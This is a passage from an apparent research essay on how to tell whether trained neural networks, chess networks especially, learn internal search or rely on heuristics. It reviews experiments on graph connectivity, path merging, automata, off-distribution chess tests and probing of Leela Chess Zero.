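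The post describes training a network as adjusting a computation with a fixed number of steps and a fixed amount of memory until its approximate answers are as good as possible. This is a different problem from writing a short program. Layers and memory used to compare candidate moves can't also be used for better heuristics. Hubinger and colleagues use human evolution as an example of a process that produced searchers, but the pressure toward short programs was stronger there because a genome has little room, while modern networks usually have more parameters than they need.

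A search program is also short partly because it repeats a few instructions in a loop. In an ordinary transformer each layer has its own weights, so training has to build a separate copy of those instructions for every repetition. So how simple a program is depends on the architecture. *Can Transformers Really Do It All?* (2026) cites work in which transformers learned the shortest RASP program that fits the data. RASP is a programming language that researchers designed to match what transformers do. The paper also cites a finding that transformers struggle to learn functions whose output changes when almost any part of the input changes, which is somewhat true of evaluating sharp chess positions.

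Search is also hard to learn because training proceeds in small steps. A rule such as "capture undefended pieces" lowers the loss as soon as a network has a rough version of it. A mechanism that generates future positions lowers the loss only if something else evaluates those positions and uses the result. Once simple features have removed most of the error, search also has less left to correct. This argument is plausible but not proven, since parts of a search might be useful for other reasons, as knowing how pieces move seemed to be in DiffuSearch.

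The post allows for exceptions, such as randomized mazes, which may have few regularities for a heuristic to exploit. Search would then need little extra computation by comparison, and a bias toward simplicity could determine which solution training finds. The post also limits its argument to procedures that evaluate several candidates, and acknowledges that training might produce other goal-directed mechanisms, such as one that works like a thermostat.

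Even for a fixed task and architecture, the solution that training finds can depend on the initial weights. *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes* (2026) describes two-layer transformers trained on tasks that need only one layer. Some initial weights led to simpler solutions that stayed accurate when the researchers removed the second attention layer, while others led to solutions that used both layers. On longer inputs, the two-layer solutions worked better for sorting numbers, but the one-layer solutions worked better for finding the smallest number.

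### Two chains and two cliques

Graph connectivity is a convenient test because it has both an exact algorithm and a heuristic that a network might learn instead. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026; not the group that built DiffuSearch) trained small transformers on this task in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*. Each training graph had 20 points, and each pair of points had an 8% chance of being linked. The network received a 20-by-20 table of links and had to output whether a route existed between each pair of points. On average, about four points in such a graph have no links at all, so a network that always answered "connected" would fail.

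A two-layer transformer got nearly all new random graphs completely right. Ye and colleagues then tested it on two kinds of very regular graph, in which the 20 points form either two separate chains of ten or two separate *cliques* of ten, groups where every point links to every other. Its accuracy fell to almost zero on both, and neither more layers nor a wide search over training settings helped. A graph counts as correct only if all 190 pairs are right, so the network may have classified many pairs correctly. Still, a program that followed links would get every pair right in both kinds of graph.

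The exact algorithm is *matrix powering*. Let A be the table of links, with a 1 for every link and a 1 on the diagonal, so that a walk may also stay where it is. The entry of A² for points *i* and *j* is

Σₘ A(*i*, *m*) × A(*m*, *j*),

which counts the two-step walks from *i* to *j*. In a chain of four points, the entry for points 1 and 3 is 1, because the only such walk goes through point 2. The entry for points 1 and 4 is 0 in A² and becomes 1 in A³. In general, Aᵏ has a positive entry for two points exactly when they are at most *k* links apart.

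Transformers are well suited to this because each layer can triple the distance covered. Suppose the network stores a row for each point that marks everything within one link. A layer compares all pairs of rows, and two rows overlap if their points are at most two links apart. For each point, the layer then adds together the rows that overlap with that point's row. Since each of those rows reaches one link further, the new row marks everything within three links. If A is the matrix of the original rows, the layer has computed A³, and the next layer computes A⁹ in the same way.

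Ye and colleagues prove that a simplified transformer with *L* layers can be right about every pair of points in all graphs whose diameter, the greatest distance between any two connected points, is at most 3ᴸ. They also prove that, if the graphs have enough points, any such transformer without negative weights fails on some graph with a diameter of 3ᴸ + 1.

The proof of this limit has two cases. If some layer marks two unconnected points as connected, one can build a graph that preserves the mistake and also contains a path of the required length. If no layer does, each layer can at most triple the distance that marks reach, so a network with L layers misses a connected pair 3ᴸ + 1 links apart. In experiments, two-layer networks were reliable for pairs up to 9 links apart and three-layer networks for pairs up to 27, but not beyond.

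The two chains of ten have a diameter of 9, so a two-layer network should be able to handle them. The failure came from the weights that training found, not from a lack of layers.

### Why distant pairs strengthen the heuristic

Renaming the points of a graph doesn't change which of them are connected. If every layer treats the points alike regardless of their names, each block of its weights has one value along the diagonal and another everywhere else. Ye and colleagues show that the weights therefore split into two parts, which they call channels.

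The *algorithmic channel* uses the diagonal values. It combines information only between points that are close in the graph, and over several layers it computes powers of A. The other channel adds up information from all the points, linked or not. It can compute each point's *degree*, or number of links, and gives a high score to pairs in which both points have many links. This works fairly well on random graphs, because well-linked points usually belong to the same large cluster. On the two cliques, every point has nine links, so this channel cannot distinguish pairs within a clique from the 100 pairs that are not connected.

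Both channels grow early in training, because both raise the scores of pairs that are obviously connected. In an experiment with a one-layer network and eight-point graphs, this phase took about 200 of 10,000 training steps. After that, the balance between the channels depends on which pairs the training graphs contain.

| Pair of points | Algorithmic channel | Effect on degree counting after the early phase |
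|---|---|---|
| Connected, at most 3ᴸ links apart | Finds the connection | Almost none |
| Connected, more than 3ᴸ links apart | Misses the connection | Strengthens it |
| Not connected | Correctly gives a score of zero | Weakens it |

The loss in the proof explains these effects. A pair with score *z* gets a probability of connection of

φ = 1 − exp(−α*z*),

where α is a positive constant. For an unconnected pair, training pushes the score down with a force of α. For a connected pair, it pushes the score up with a force of α(1/φ − 1). When the algorithmic channel has already found the connection, φ is close to 1 and the upward force is close to zero. When the points are too far apart, that channel contributes nothing and φ stays low. At φ = 0.1 the upward force is 9α, nine times as strong as the downward force from an unconnected pair. Only the degree-counting channel can respond to it.

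A heuristic can become useful when the training data includes cases that the algorithm can't handle with the available layers. Ye and colleagues tested this by training networks with L layers only on graphs with a diameter of at most 3ᴸ. In the one-layer network, nearly all the weight moved into the algorithmic channel. An ordinary two-layer transformer, trained on 20-point graphs with a diameter of at most 9, succeeded on the two chains and also did better on the two cliques than it had without the restriction. Including a small share of graphs beyond the limit did no harm. A network could still classify the chains perfectly if the algorithmic channel held at least about 90% of its weight, as Ye and colleagues measure it.

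Training worked best when the graphs' diameters went right up to the network's limit, which is 3 for a one-layer network. When the training graphs had diameters of at most 2, the one-layer network handled short chains but failed on longer ones. When the diameters went up to 4, it struggled with both.

The proofs rely on several simplifications. Each layer of the simplified transformer consists only of a simple form of attention and appends its output to its input instead of adding the two. The weights can't be negative, they start with the symmetric structure described above, and training follows the average over all random graphs rather than a finite sample. The proof that the heuristic disappears also assumes that the penalty from disconnected graphs outweighs the reward from connected ones. The experiments relaxed some of these conditions. For instance, they allowed negative weights, and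 the weights still moved toward the symmetric form.

The original network probably used more than degrees, because it did too well on the random graphs to have used degrees alone. Each point in an isolated pair has one link, and so does a point at the edge of a large cluster, yet the network nearly always told such cases apart. A mixture of the two channels fits these results better, and Ye and colleagues found such a mixture in the weights of their simplified networks. The heuristic part did no visible harm until the test graphs changed.

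Matrix powering is a real algorithm, but it doesn't meet all four conditions for search. It represents states several steps ahead and generates them by following links. However, determining connectivity doesn't require a choice, so there are no alternatives to compare.

### Path merging

In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024), Saparov and colleagues gave transformers a related task that does require a choice. The network received a start, a goal and a graph with one-way links and no loops, and had to name the next point on a route to the goal. An example's difficulty depends on its *lookahead*, the number of steps one has to follow from the start before the right branch becomes clear.

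The researchers compared three ways of generating the training graphs. Random graphs mostly had a lookahead of one or two. Star-shaped graphs had several chains leading out from the start. A third, *balanced* set included every lookahead equally often, and its design made simple heuristics useless. All the networks had six layers and trained on 883 million examples.

Networks trained on random graphs failed at larger lookaheads, including some that occasionally appeared in training, such as five. The network trained on balanced graphs was nearly perfect on all three kinds of graph. A network trained on lookaheads of up to 12 also handled 13 and 14, but nothing longer.

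They then examined how the successful networks produced their answers. For each input, they altered the attention between pairs of items, recorded which changes affected the answer, and traced the important connections back to the input. They found that the networks store, for each point, a set of other points reachable from it. If point 1 can reach 3, and 3 can reach 5, a layer merges the two sets so that point 1's set includes 5. The sets can double in size with each layer. The researchers found this *path merging* in almost all the inputs they examined from the trained networks, but not in an untrained control network.

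Path merging works on every point at once, including many unrelated to the route, whereas a textbook search starts at one point and works outward. Processing every point would be wasteful on an ordinary processor, but a transformer does the extra work in parallel, without using extra layers. Path merging also weakens the argument based on how much computation search needs, because a search that fits the architecture can cover long routes in six layers. It clearly meets the first two conditions for search. Whether it meets the other two depends on how the network uses the sets of the branches it rejects, which tracing the successful route doesn't fully show.

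The networks learned a less than ideal version of the algorithm, in which many merges combined smaller sets than were available at that layer. This is probably because the networks had more layers than their training graphs required, and it would explain why they could not go far beyond the lookaheads they had trained on. Saparov and colleagues also say that the networks may use other algorithms or heuristics on some inputs.

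As the graphs grew, the share of eight-layer training runs that succeeded fell to almost zero. On graphs of up to 31 points, larger networks reached a mediocre solution faster but did not reach the good one more reliably. Saparov and colleagues conclude that more scale is unlikely to produce robust search, though they don't rule out that much larger networks or a different training procedure would. Their networks were tiny, so the results are better evidence that this kind of search is hard to learn through training than that large models lack it.

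### Learning to write out a depth-first search

Writing down the steps of a search makes each decision easier. *Depth-first search* follows one branch until it reaches the goal or a dead end, then backs up and tries the next. Saparov and colleagues trained three-layer networks to continue such a search from a list of the points already visited, and the networks learned to do this at every graph size tested. Larger graphs still made learning harder, and larger networks needed fewer examples but more total computation.

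Ma and Sojoudi (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, prove a more optimistic result for a special case. The first layer of their two-layer network gives each item in the text access to the one before it, so the network can recognize links and earlier moves. In the second layer, one attention head gives a high score to any unvisited point that the current point links to, and another gives a lower score to the point from which the search arrived. The network moves to the point with the highest score, so the search goes forward whenever it can and otherwise backs up.

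Ma and Sojoudi train these two heads on written searches of a single small graph, with its points renamed in every possible way. The graph is a short chain that leads to a central point with several dead ends. They prove that this training drives the network's error toward zero on every valid partial search of every graph with the same number of points. In an experiment with 16-point graphs, the trained network eventually chose a correct step in all 64,325 test situations, which came from 300 random graphs.

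This doesn't contradict the failures on larger graphs. Saparov and colleagues trained every weight from a random start, while Ma and Sojoudi fixed the first layer and part of the second, and chose symmetric initial weights for the rest. Eight numbers describe all the weights that training changes. The starting point still matters, because if all the initial values are equal, the head for backing up never becomes active under one common way of computing the updates. The proof shows that training can assemble a search from parts that are already in place, and the earlier experiments suggest that finding those parts is harder.

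As with the written maze searches, no single forward pass has to contain a search, because the next step doesn't depend on where any branch leads. Ma and Sojoudi do describe deeper networks that look further ahead before each step: 1 + 2ᵏ⁻³ steps for *k* layers, or 9 steps for six layers. But they constructed those weights by hand and did not show that training finds them.

### Shortcuts that can be exact

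*Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) shows that a solution can skip the intended steps without being a rough guess. The transformers in the study were trained to imitate *automata*, simple machines that read one symbol at a time and update an internal state. One automaton tracks whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even. The obvious method reads the symbols in order and flips a bit at every 1, so 100 symbols take 100 sequential steps.

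A transformer with a few layers can't take that many steps, but it can combine them in the same way as the heaps of counters, which covers 100 symbols in seven rounds. For odd and even, a single layer is enough. Its attention can count the 1s, and the rest of the layer can calculate whether the total is odd. Liu and colleagues call a solution like these a *shortcut* if it needs far fewer layers than there are steps. A shortcut in this sense may be right on every input.

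Liu and colleagues trained transformers with up to 16 layers on 19 automata, and the best of 20 runs exceeded 99% accuracy on new sequences for every automaton. Memorization can't explain this, since the networks saw at most a million sequences out of at least 2¹⁰⁰. But performance dropped on longer sequences and on sequences with an unusual number of 1s. They think the networks had learned to count and then convert the count into an answer, and that the conversion failed for counts that were rare in training. When each symbol is equally likely to be 0 or 1, fewer than one 100-symbol sequence in a billion contains 80 or more 1s. The counting may have been general while the conversion worked more like a small lookup table.

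Recurrent networks, which process one symbol at a time, stayed accurate on these tests. Transformers did too when Liu and colleagues trained them to write down the state after each symbol and to attend mostly to recent symbols. The architecture and the written steps changed which solution training found, even though the task was the same.

### A rule with one case missing

Gray (2026), in *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen*, describes a case that a network is certain to get wrong if it only *interpolates*, as these failures might suggest networks do. Interpolating means answering new cases by their similarity to training examples. In Gray's task, each cell in a row of 101 contains a 0 or a 1. At each step, a cell becomes 1 if it and its two neighbors contain an odd number of 1s, and otherwise it becomes 0. Three cells can form only eight patterns, and Gray removed one of them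 from the training loss wherever it occurred.

Suppose the missing pattern is 111, which gives 1. The three closest patterns, 110, 101 and 011, each differ from it in one cell, and all give 0. Of the seven remaining patterns, four give 0 and three give 1. Gray proves that nearest-neighbor methods and several other similarity-based methods therefore get the missing case wrong.

With short training, a two-layer transformer still got it right in 8 of 80 runs. Gray then trained for more than four times as long on the patterns where the short runs had failed, and 47 of 60 runs succeeded. In the best networks, the output matched the full rule exactly. Accuracy on the missing case stayed near zero until the network was right on about 85% of the visible cases, then rose sharply.

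The network had indirect evidence about the missing pattern. During training it predicted four steps in a row, using each prediction as the input for the next, so a wrong answer for that pattern led to later errors in visible places. Gray checked that two steps of data determine the missing answer, while one step does not. The result is compatible with the equal-loss argument because the training loss did depend on the missing case. On a related rule with wider patterns, all ten runs succeeded when training could trace errors back through the intermediate predictions, and none did when the network predicted only one step.

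A second experiment used pairs of operations on whole numbers, with one pair missing from training. Networks that wrote out the intermediate result solved 28% to 73% of the problems with the missing pair, depending on the pair. Without the intermediate result, they solved 6% to 33%. Both experiments are small and artificial, as Gray acknowledges, and neither rule involves search. But they are evidence against the view that a transformer can only match new positions to similar old ones.

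### What this predicts for a chess network

None of these experiments used chess, but their results may also apply to chess networks. Stockfish's evaluations often depend on lines much longer than a 16-layer network could search. Such positions resemble the connected pairs that are too far apart for matrix powering, so they may strengthen heuristics in the same way. If so, training on positions where a shallow search already gives Stockfish's answer should make the network rely more on search.

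The comparison is imperfect because training removes degree counting for its obvious mistakes on disconnected graphs. Good chess heuristics are often right even in positions that a short search could solve, so training would do much less to remove them. A closer chess equivalent of the balanced graphs might be a set of positions where the most natural-looking move fails because of a short combination. Ordinary games contain some of these, but also many quiet positions where looking ahead changes little.

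The form of the training target also affects which solution a network learns. A network trained to predict one move per position gets no direct signal about the positions in between, unlike the networks that predicted several steps of Gray's rule. That makes search harder to learn, but Saparov and colleagues' networks still learned path merging from single next steps. Neither the simplicity of search nor the amount of computation it needs is therefore enough to predict what a trained network does. The same architecture could learn to search when trained on one set of positions and to rely on heuristics when trained on another.

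## Testing on inputs unlike the training data

The training data affect whether a network learns to search, but the training loss doesn't show which solution it found. Testing the network on *off-distribution* inputs, which are impossible or very rare under the training distribution, can tell us more because search and heuristics may give different answers on them.

In a good test, the tester first writes down what each candidate algorithm would do, finds inputs on which those predictions differ, and checks that the inputs still pose the same task. The tester then runs the network on these inputs and updates the odds between the candidates.

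### Changing one rule

Suppose a network for the counter-taking game receives the heap size *n* and the largest number of counters a player may take, *k*. In training, *k* was always 3. When *k* = 4, a player wins by leaving a multiple of five counters instead of a multiple of four. From a heap of 12, the only winning move is then to take two.

| Program | Move from 12 counters when *k* = 4 | Searches? |
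|---|---|---|
| Minimax that reads *k* | 2 | Yes |
| Minimax with a limit of 3 built in | 1 | Yes |
| *n* mod 4, or 1 if that is 0 | 1 | No |
| *n* mod (*k* + 1), or 1 if that is 0 | 2 | No |
| 20-entry table from training | 1 | No |

A network that takes two cannot be using the mod-4 rule or the table. But it may be dividing by *k* + 1, and no choice of *n* and *k* can distinguish that formula from minimax. A network that takes one may still be searching, but using the old limit to determine which moves to consider. The test therefore distinguishes programs that use *k* from programs that ignore it, but both groups include search algorithms.

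The choice of heap matters too. With *k* = 4, the mod-4 rule and minimax make the same move from 1, 2, 3, 5, 16 and 20 counters, so testing those heaps can't distinguish the two methods. From 10 and 15 the moves differ, but every move loses. Only the other 12 heaps of up to 20 counters are useful tests.

In *Probing Policy-Level Memorization in Reasoning LLMs via Atomic Chess*, Co and Konuganti chose their positions on the same principle. They picked 200 positions where the best move in ordinary chess is a severe blunder in atomic chess, in which a capture also blows up the pieces next to it. Two language models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, gave up 2.1 to 4.6 times as much of their winning chances under atomic rules as under ordinary rules in the same positions. This difference was hidden without the selection. In some of their written reasoning, the models worked out that a move would fail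 and then played it anyway. That would violate the fourth condition for search, since the evaluation exists but does not determine the choice.

A wrong answer on an altered task is hard to interpret if the network didn't take the change into account. Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, therefore paired each altered task with an easier question about the alteration. In one task, they swapped the starting squares of the knights and bishops and asked language models whether short chess openings were legal. As a control, they asked where those pieces now started. Across 11 tasks, GPT-4 usually passed the control but did worse on the altered task than on the familiar one. The network in the counter-taking game can't answer questions, but a heap of four can serve as a similar control. With *k* = 4, taking all four counters wins at once. If the network takes one counter instead,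 it is probably ignoring *k*, and its move from 12 is little evidence of whether it looks ahead.

Ignoring *k* is in fact what one should expect. Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum*, studied networks trained on inputs of +1 or −1 with one input frozen at +1. If the target is

*x*₁*x*₂ + *x*₁*x*₃*x*₄

and *x*₁ is always 1 in training, the function *x*₂ + *x*₃*x*₄ fits the data just as well. So does the target plus (1 − *x*₁) times anything at all. Abbe and colleagues proved that several simplified kinds of network settle on the solution that multiplies as few inputs together as possible, which here leaves out *x*₁. Their experiments found a similar tendency in transformers. A fairer test of the counter-taking network would vary *k* in training, say among 2, 3, 5 and 6, and keep 4 for the test. Ignoring *k* would then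 cost the network accuracy during training.

### Updating the odds

Networks rarely pass or fail every trial, so the predictions have to be success rates. Suppose that a network that searches should succeed in 90% of certain off-distribution positions, and one that relies on heuristics in 60%. If the network succeeds in 17 of 20, the likelihood ratio is

(0.9 / 0.6)¹⁷ × (0.1 / 0.4)³ ≈ 15.

Someone who started with odds of four to one against search would now have odds of nearly four to one in favor. With 14 successes instead of 17, the likelihood ratio would be about 14 to 1 against search.

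The answer depends heavily on the assumed 60% success rate for heuristics. If good heuristics would succeed in 80% of the positions, 17 successes give a ratio of 0.93, which is practically no evidence. Testers therefore need to estimate how often heuristics succeed on the same positions, perhaps by testing a network too shallow to search. The formula also treats the trials as independent. Twenty positions built around one checkmating pattern may provide little more evidence than a single trial.

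### A chess network on impossible boards

Anna Mészáros, Patrik Reizinger and Ferenc Huszár ran the most thorough test of this kind on an imitation-trained chess network in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*. They trained a 270-million-parameter transformer to output the move that Stockfish 16 had labeled best in each ChessBench position, and used Stockfish 17 only to grade the results.

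Before training, the researchers removed about 2.5 million of the 528 million positions. In these positions, a player had more pieces of one type than at the start of a game, or two bishops on squares of the same color, which normally happens only after a pawn promotes. Such boards therefore had zero probability in training. The test sets included boards of this kind and three artificial kinds. The first came from Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces behind the pawns, subject to some restrictions. The second dropped those restrictions. The third, called "Knights and Rooks", had two kings, two to four white rooks and three to fifteen white knights.

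| Test positions | Legal moves | Matches Stockfish's first choice | Among Stockfish's top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary puzzles | 100% | 70.5% | 87.2% |
| Ordinary game positions | 100% | 56.3% | 79.5% |
| Off-distribution puzzles | 99.6% | 67.7% | 84.8% |
| Extra pieces | 97.2% | 30.5% | 39.5% |
| Bishops on the same color | 97.6% | 30.6% | 45.5% |
| Chess960 starting positions | 96.5% | 22.7% | 52.2% |
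| Other shuffled starts | 97.0% | 22.8% | 49.9% |
| Knights and Rooks | 90.2% | 2.0% | 3.7% |

The clearest result is that the network chose a legal move nine times out of ten, even on boards with unrealistic numbers of knights, although nothing restricted it to legal moves. It must have learned something general about how pieces move, which a table of training positions could not supply. A search needs this knowledge to generate future positions, but a network can use it to choose legal moves without representing the positions that follow.

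All four illegal moves in the off-distribution puzzles involved a pinned piece, which may not move because that would expose its own king. Pins appeared in 342 puzzles, so the network usually handled them correctly. It might have done this by working out the opponent's next capture, or by using a rule about pieces that stand between a king and an enemy rook, bishop or queen.

In puzzles, the network did almost as well on impossible boards as on ordinary ones. The gap was 2.8 points, which chance alone could easily produce with 1,000 puzzles in each set. The share of complete solutions fell from 58.8% to 54.7%, although the off-distribution solutions were slightly shorter on average. Tactical skill evidently carried over to boards with extra pieces. A search should carry over in this way, but so should heuristics about attacks and escape squares, because a second queen attacks like the first.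 The network is certainly not equivalent to a reliable deep search, since Stockfish limited to depth 10 found the correct first move in 97.2% of the off-distribution puzzles.

The lower figures elsewhere are harder to interpret because they measure agreement with one engine's choice, not the quality of the move. Even on ordinary positions, Stockfish 17 matched Stockfish 16's label only 63% of the time. Puzzles have a single good move, but a player with an extra queen may have a dozen winning moves, so a move can differ from the engine's choice and still win.

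This problem is most serious for Knights and Rooks. White has an overwhelming advantage and many winning moves, and the ChessBench labels did not train the network to prefer the quickest checkmate. By a rough count, these boards average 60 to 70 legal moves, so a player choosing at random would match Stockfish about as often as the network did. Mészáros and colleagues are probably right to count this as a failure to adapt, but the 2% match rate doesn't show that the network was giving up wins.

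The starting positions show more clearly how the network behaves on unfamiliar inputs. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023) reports that as inputs move away from the training data, a network's outputs often approach a constant, close to the best guess it could make without seeing the input. In the 959 unfamiliar Chess960 starting positions, the network advanced the pawn on d2 or c2 two squares in 695 cases, while Stockfish did so in 267. The network matched Stockfish's move 22.7% of the time, only modestly better than the 15.6% that a program would have achieved by always playing the d-pawn. The network's choices were not necessarily bad, since many first moves are about equally good, but they suggest that it relied more on its usual openings than on the arrangement of the pieces.

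### Whole games under changed conditions

Mészáros and colleagues also entered the network in tournaments against the five weakest of Stockfish's 21 skill levels, playing 100 games against each. For Horde, a variant in which White has 36 pawns and no king, the opponents were versions of Fairy-Stockfish, an engine that supports chess variants. Separately, the network played on Lichess.

| | Standard chess | Chess960 | Horde |
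|---|---|---|---|
| Legal moves | 99.9% | 99.4% | 96.0% |
| Place among six players | 3rd | 5th | 6th |
| Share of points in the tournament | 61% | 36% | 15% |
| Lichess rating | 1550 | 1571 | 1178 |
| Average rating of Lichess opponents | 1572 | 2041 | 1650 |
| Lichess games against humans | 14% | 57% | 76% |

The network's rating relative to the same five opponents was about 240 points lower in Chess960 than in standard chess. Stockfish played the first ten moves for both sides in the Chess960 games, so bad opening moves can't explain the drop. The unfamiliar arrangements that remained after those moves still hurt the network more than they hurt its opponents, which generate and compare future positions wherever the pieces stand. This counts against the idea that the network had learned a version of Stockfish's procedure that works equally well in all positions. It is weaker evidence against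 a short search that relies on learned estimates, since those estimates could have become less accurate in unfamiliar positions.

The fall seems to disappear on Lichess. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that human opponents also depend on familiar patterns and memorized openings, so shuffling the pieces hurts both sides. That may be true, but the two ratings come from games against very different opponents. The network scored 30% in Chess960. If every opponent had been rated 2041, that score would imply a rating near 1900, not 1571. The opponents' ratings probably varied widely, and 100 games against them can't establish that the network plays both variants equally well.

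Horde changes Black's goal to capturing every white piece, because White has no king to checkmate. Nothing in training rewarded that goal. The network won 31 of 250 games as White and, according to the table of results, 45 of 250 as Black. (The text gives 76 for Black, which appears to be the total for both colors.) Capturing undefended pieces is useful in both Horde and standard chess, so a heuristic learned from standard chess could account for those wins. The losses are weak evidence about whether the network searches, since even a perfect search would play badly if it compared positions by the chance of checkmate.

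The later conference version, *Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Rule-Based and Strategic Reasoning in Chess Transformers*, is more cautious than the original title. It describes the network's rule-based reasoning as robust and its strategic reasoning as more limited. It is uncertain how far either finding applies to stronger networks, because this one was rated 1493 in blitz games on Lichess, far below the largest ChessBench network.

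### Searchers that fail and heuristics that pass

A search depends on its evaluation and its model of the moves, and either can fail on unfamiliar inputs. Programs known to search can therefore serve as a control. In *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026) tested language models on well-known openings, positions reached by random moves, and boards with pieces scattered at random. They gave the same positions to Leela with its tree search switched on. Leela's average loss per move ranged from 3.9 to 53.7 centipawns across the kinds of position, a factor of nearly 14. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning lost about 16 times as much per move on the random boards as in the openings. GPT-5 played far worse in absolute terms, but we could not tell from the relative decline alone which of the two was searching. Pleiss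 and colleagues acknowledge that their unfamiliar positions may also be harder, and they put more weight on illegal moves because the rules are the same on every board.

*Diversifying AI* (2023) describes a case where the evaluation is clearly at fault. In an artificial drawn position, AlphaZero's network predicted a win for White after either of the two legal moves. AlphaZero's tree search corrected the estimate, but a search of only a few moves inside a network might not have looked far enough ahead. An evaluation can also fail by staying the same when it should change. In *EngineLab*, Gu and Yuan measured how much 11 strategic features contributed to winning across seven chess variants, and found that six of the features helped in some variants and hurt in others. A program that used weights from ordinary chess would therefore favor the wrong features in some variants, even if its search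 worked correctly.

An agent that competently pursues the wrong goal is not necessarily searching either. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) distinguishes agents that become incompetent in a new setting from agents that stay competent but pursue an unintended goal, and notes that the second kind of failure can happen without an internal optimizer. In the maze with blue doors, a heuristic that always moves toward red would look as purposeful as a search for red objects.

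These possibilities change the likelihood calculation. Suppose a searching network's evaluation has an even chance of failing on the test positions, and that failure would lower its success rate from 90% to 50%. We would still expect a network that relies on heuristics to succeed 60% of the time.

| Successes in 20 | Ratio if the evaluation always works | Ratio if it fails half the time |
|---|---|---|
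| 17 | 15 to 1 for search | 8 to 1 for search |
| 10 | 18,000 to 1 against search | 1.3 to 1 against search |

A bad result that seemed decisive becomes almost worthless as evidence, though a good result keeps half its force. For failures to be informative again, the tester has to check the parts separately, for example by using positions where a short forced line ends in checkmate. A search can solve these without estimating the value of an unclear position, though it still has to recognize checkmate.

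Heuristics can also pass tests that seem to require search. *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026) disguised Nim, a game of taking counters from several heaps, by rewording its rules. Under one rewording, GPT-5.4 and GLM-5.2 named the game in only 75.7% and 71.3% of their reasoning summaries but still played almost perfectly. The paper takes this as a sign of reasoning at the time of the decision rather than recall. But that reasoning need not be a search through future moves, because Nim has a short formula that a model could apply without naming the game.

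A changed task may also be harder for any algorithm. In an example from Wu and colleagues, a musician asked to name a note of a familiar tune in an unusual key might recall the tune in its usual key and then transpose it, which adds a step. Some conditions meant to be new may also have appeared in training, which makes a model seem more flexible than it is. Wu and colleagues found that models that did better on familiar tasks usually did better on the altered ones too, and they conclude that general and memorized procedures can coexist. The graph network that failed on two chains had such a mixture, so it could fail there and still have learned part of the exact algorithm.

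### Errors sorted by depth

Errors on familiar inputs can also provide evidence if they are sorted by how far ahead a search must look to avoid them. Suppose a program for the original game, with *k* = 3, searches three moves ahead, treats unfinished games as even, and takes one counter when moves tie. It plays correctly from every heap up to seven, because each win there takes at most three moves. At nine, the tie rule happens to give the right move, so the program makes its first mistake at 10. A search five moves deep makes its first mistake at 14, the 20-entry table makes its first at 22, and the remainder rule never makes one.

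For chess, a tester could record the smallest depth at which Stockfish solves each puzzle and then compare the network's success rate at each depth. Depths of 10 and more don't separate the puzzles well, since Stockfish already finds nearly every first move at depth 10. Forced checkmates of known length are a better choice. The original Chessformer network in the self-play experiment did much worse on mates in four than on puzzles in general, so longer lines seem harder for it.

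A gradual decline like this fits a selective search that sometimes discards the right move. It also fits heuristics, because longer combinations tend to involve rarer patterns. To separate the two, the tester would vary how common the patterns are while keeping depth fixed, and vary depth while keeping the patterns equally common. Errors that depend mainly on depth would favor search, and errors that depend mainly on how common the patterns are would favor heuristics, although a search that relies on pattern recognition to choose its moves could also make more errors on rare patterns.

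### No test set is the last one

Testing a network on a million strange positions only adds those positions to the inputs on which its answers are known. The argument from equal loss applies to this larger set as it did to the training data, and by Moore's theorem no finite experiment rules out every other machine. Tests designed to distinguish between particular algorithms do so much better than random tests, but only for algorithms that someone has thought of.

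Even in a game small enough to test every input, the tests may not identify the algorithm a network implements. *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games* (2026) describes a network for Nim with three heaps of up to seven counters, which has 512 possible states. Its builders set the network's 4,323 parameters directly from the known formula for the game. The network agrees with an exhaustive solver in all 512 states and never loses from any of the 448 where a win is possible. For Wythoff's game, where players may also take equal numbers from both heaps, the same method needs a stored entry for every state, which makes the network close to a lookup table. The builders know that the Nim network applies a formula because they programmed it to, but someone who saw only its moves could test every state without finding that out.

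## Looking inside the network: the case of Leela Chess Zero

Besides studying the Nim network's moves, anyone with access to its internals can record its activations, change some of them and see whether its answer changes. Several researchers have done this with Leela's policy network, which learned to predict how often a search visits each move.

The version of Leela that the researchers studied has 15 layers and about 109 million parameters. It treats the 64 squares of the board much as a language model treats words. Each square has a list of 768 numbers, which every layer updates, and 24 attention heads in each layer carry information between squares. Researchers can therefore examine what the network stores for a particular square and where that information goes.

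### Probes, ablation and patching

A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train to predict something, such as a future move, from a network's activations. If a simple probe succeeds, the activations contain that information in an accessible form, but the network may not use it. The probe might also compute the answer itself from board information in the activations. To check for this, researchers usually train the same probe on a copy of the network with random weights.

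*Ablation* sets part of a network to zero. If the output changes, the output depended on that part in some way, though the change may only be due to the remaining parts working poorly with a value they never normally receive. If the output stays the same, another part may have compensated for the loss.

*Activation patching* uses more natural values, copied from a run on another input, as He and colleagues did with hidden units. If the output changes, the copied part carried information that differs between the inputs and affects the answer. The choice of inputs matters because almost every part of the network would seem important if the two chess positions were unrelated.

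In the counter-taking game, a network that plays by the remainder rule might also compute whether each heap it could leave is a losing one, without using the results to choose its move. A probe would find those values, which might look like evidence of search. But overwriting them would not change this network's move, whereas it would change the move of a network that chooses by comparing them.

### Future moves in Leela's activations

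In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues used all three methods on Leela. They count each player's turn as a separate move, so the "third move" is the starting player's second. In one of their puzzles, White sacrifices a knight on g6, Black's pawn has to capture it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4, the third move's target square.

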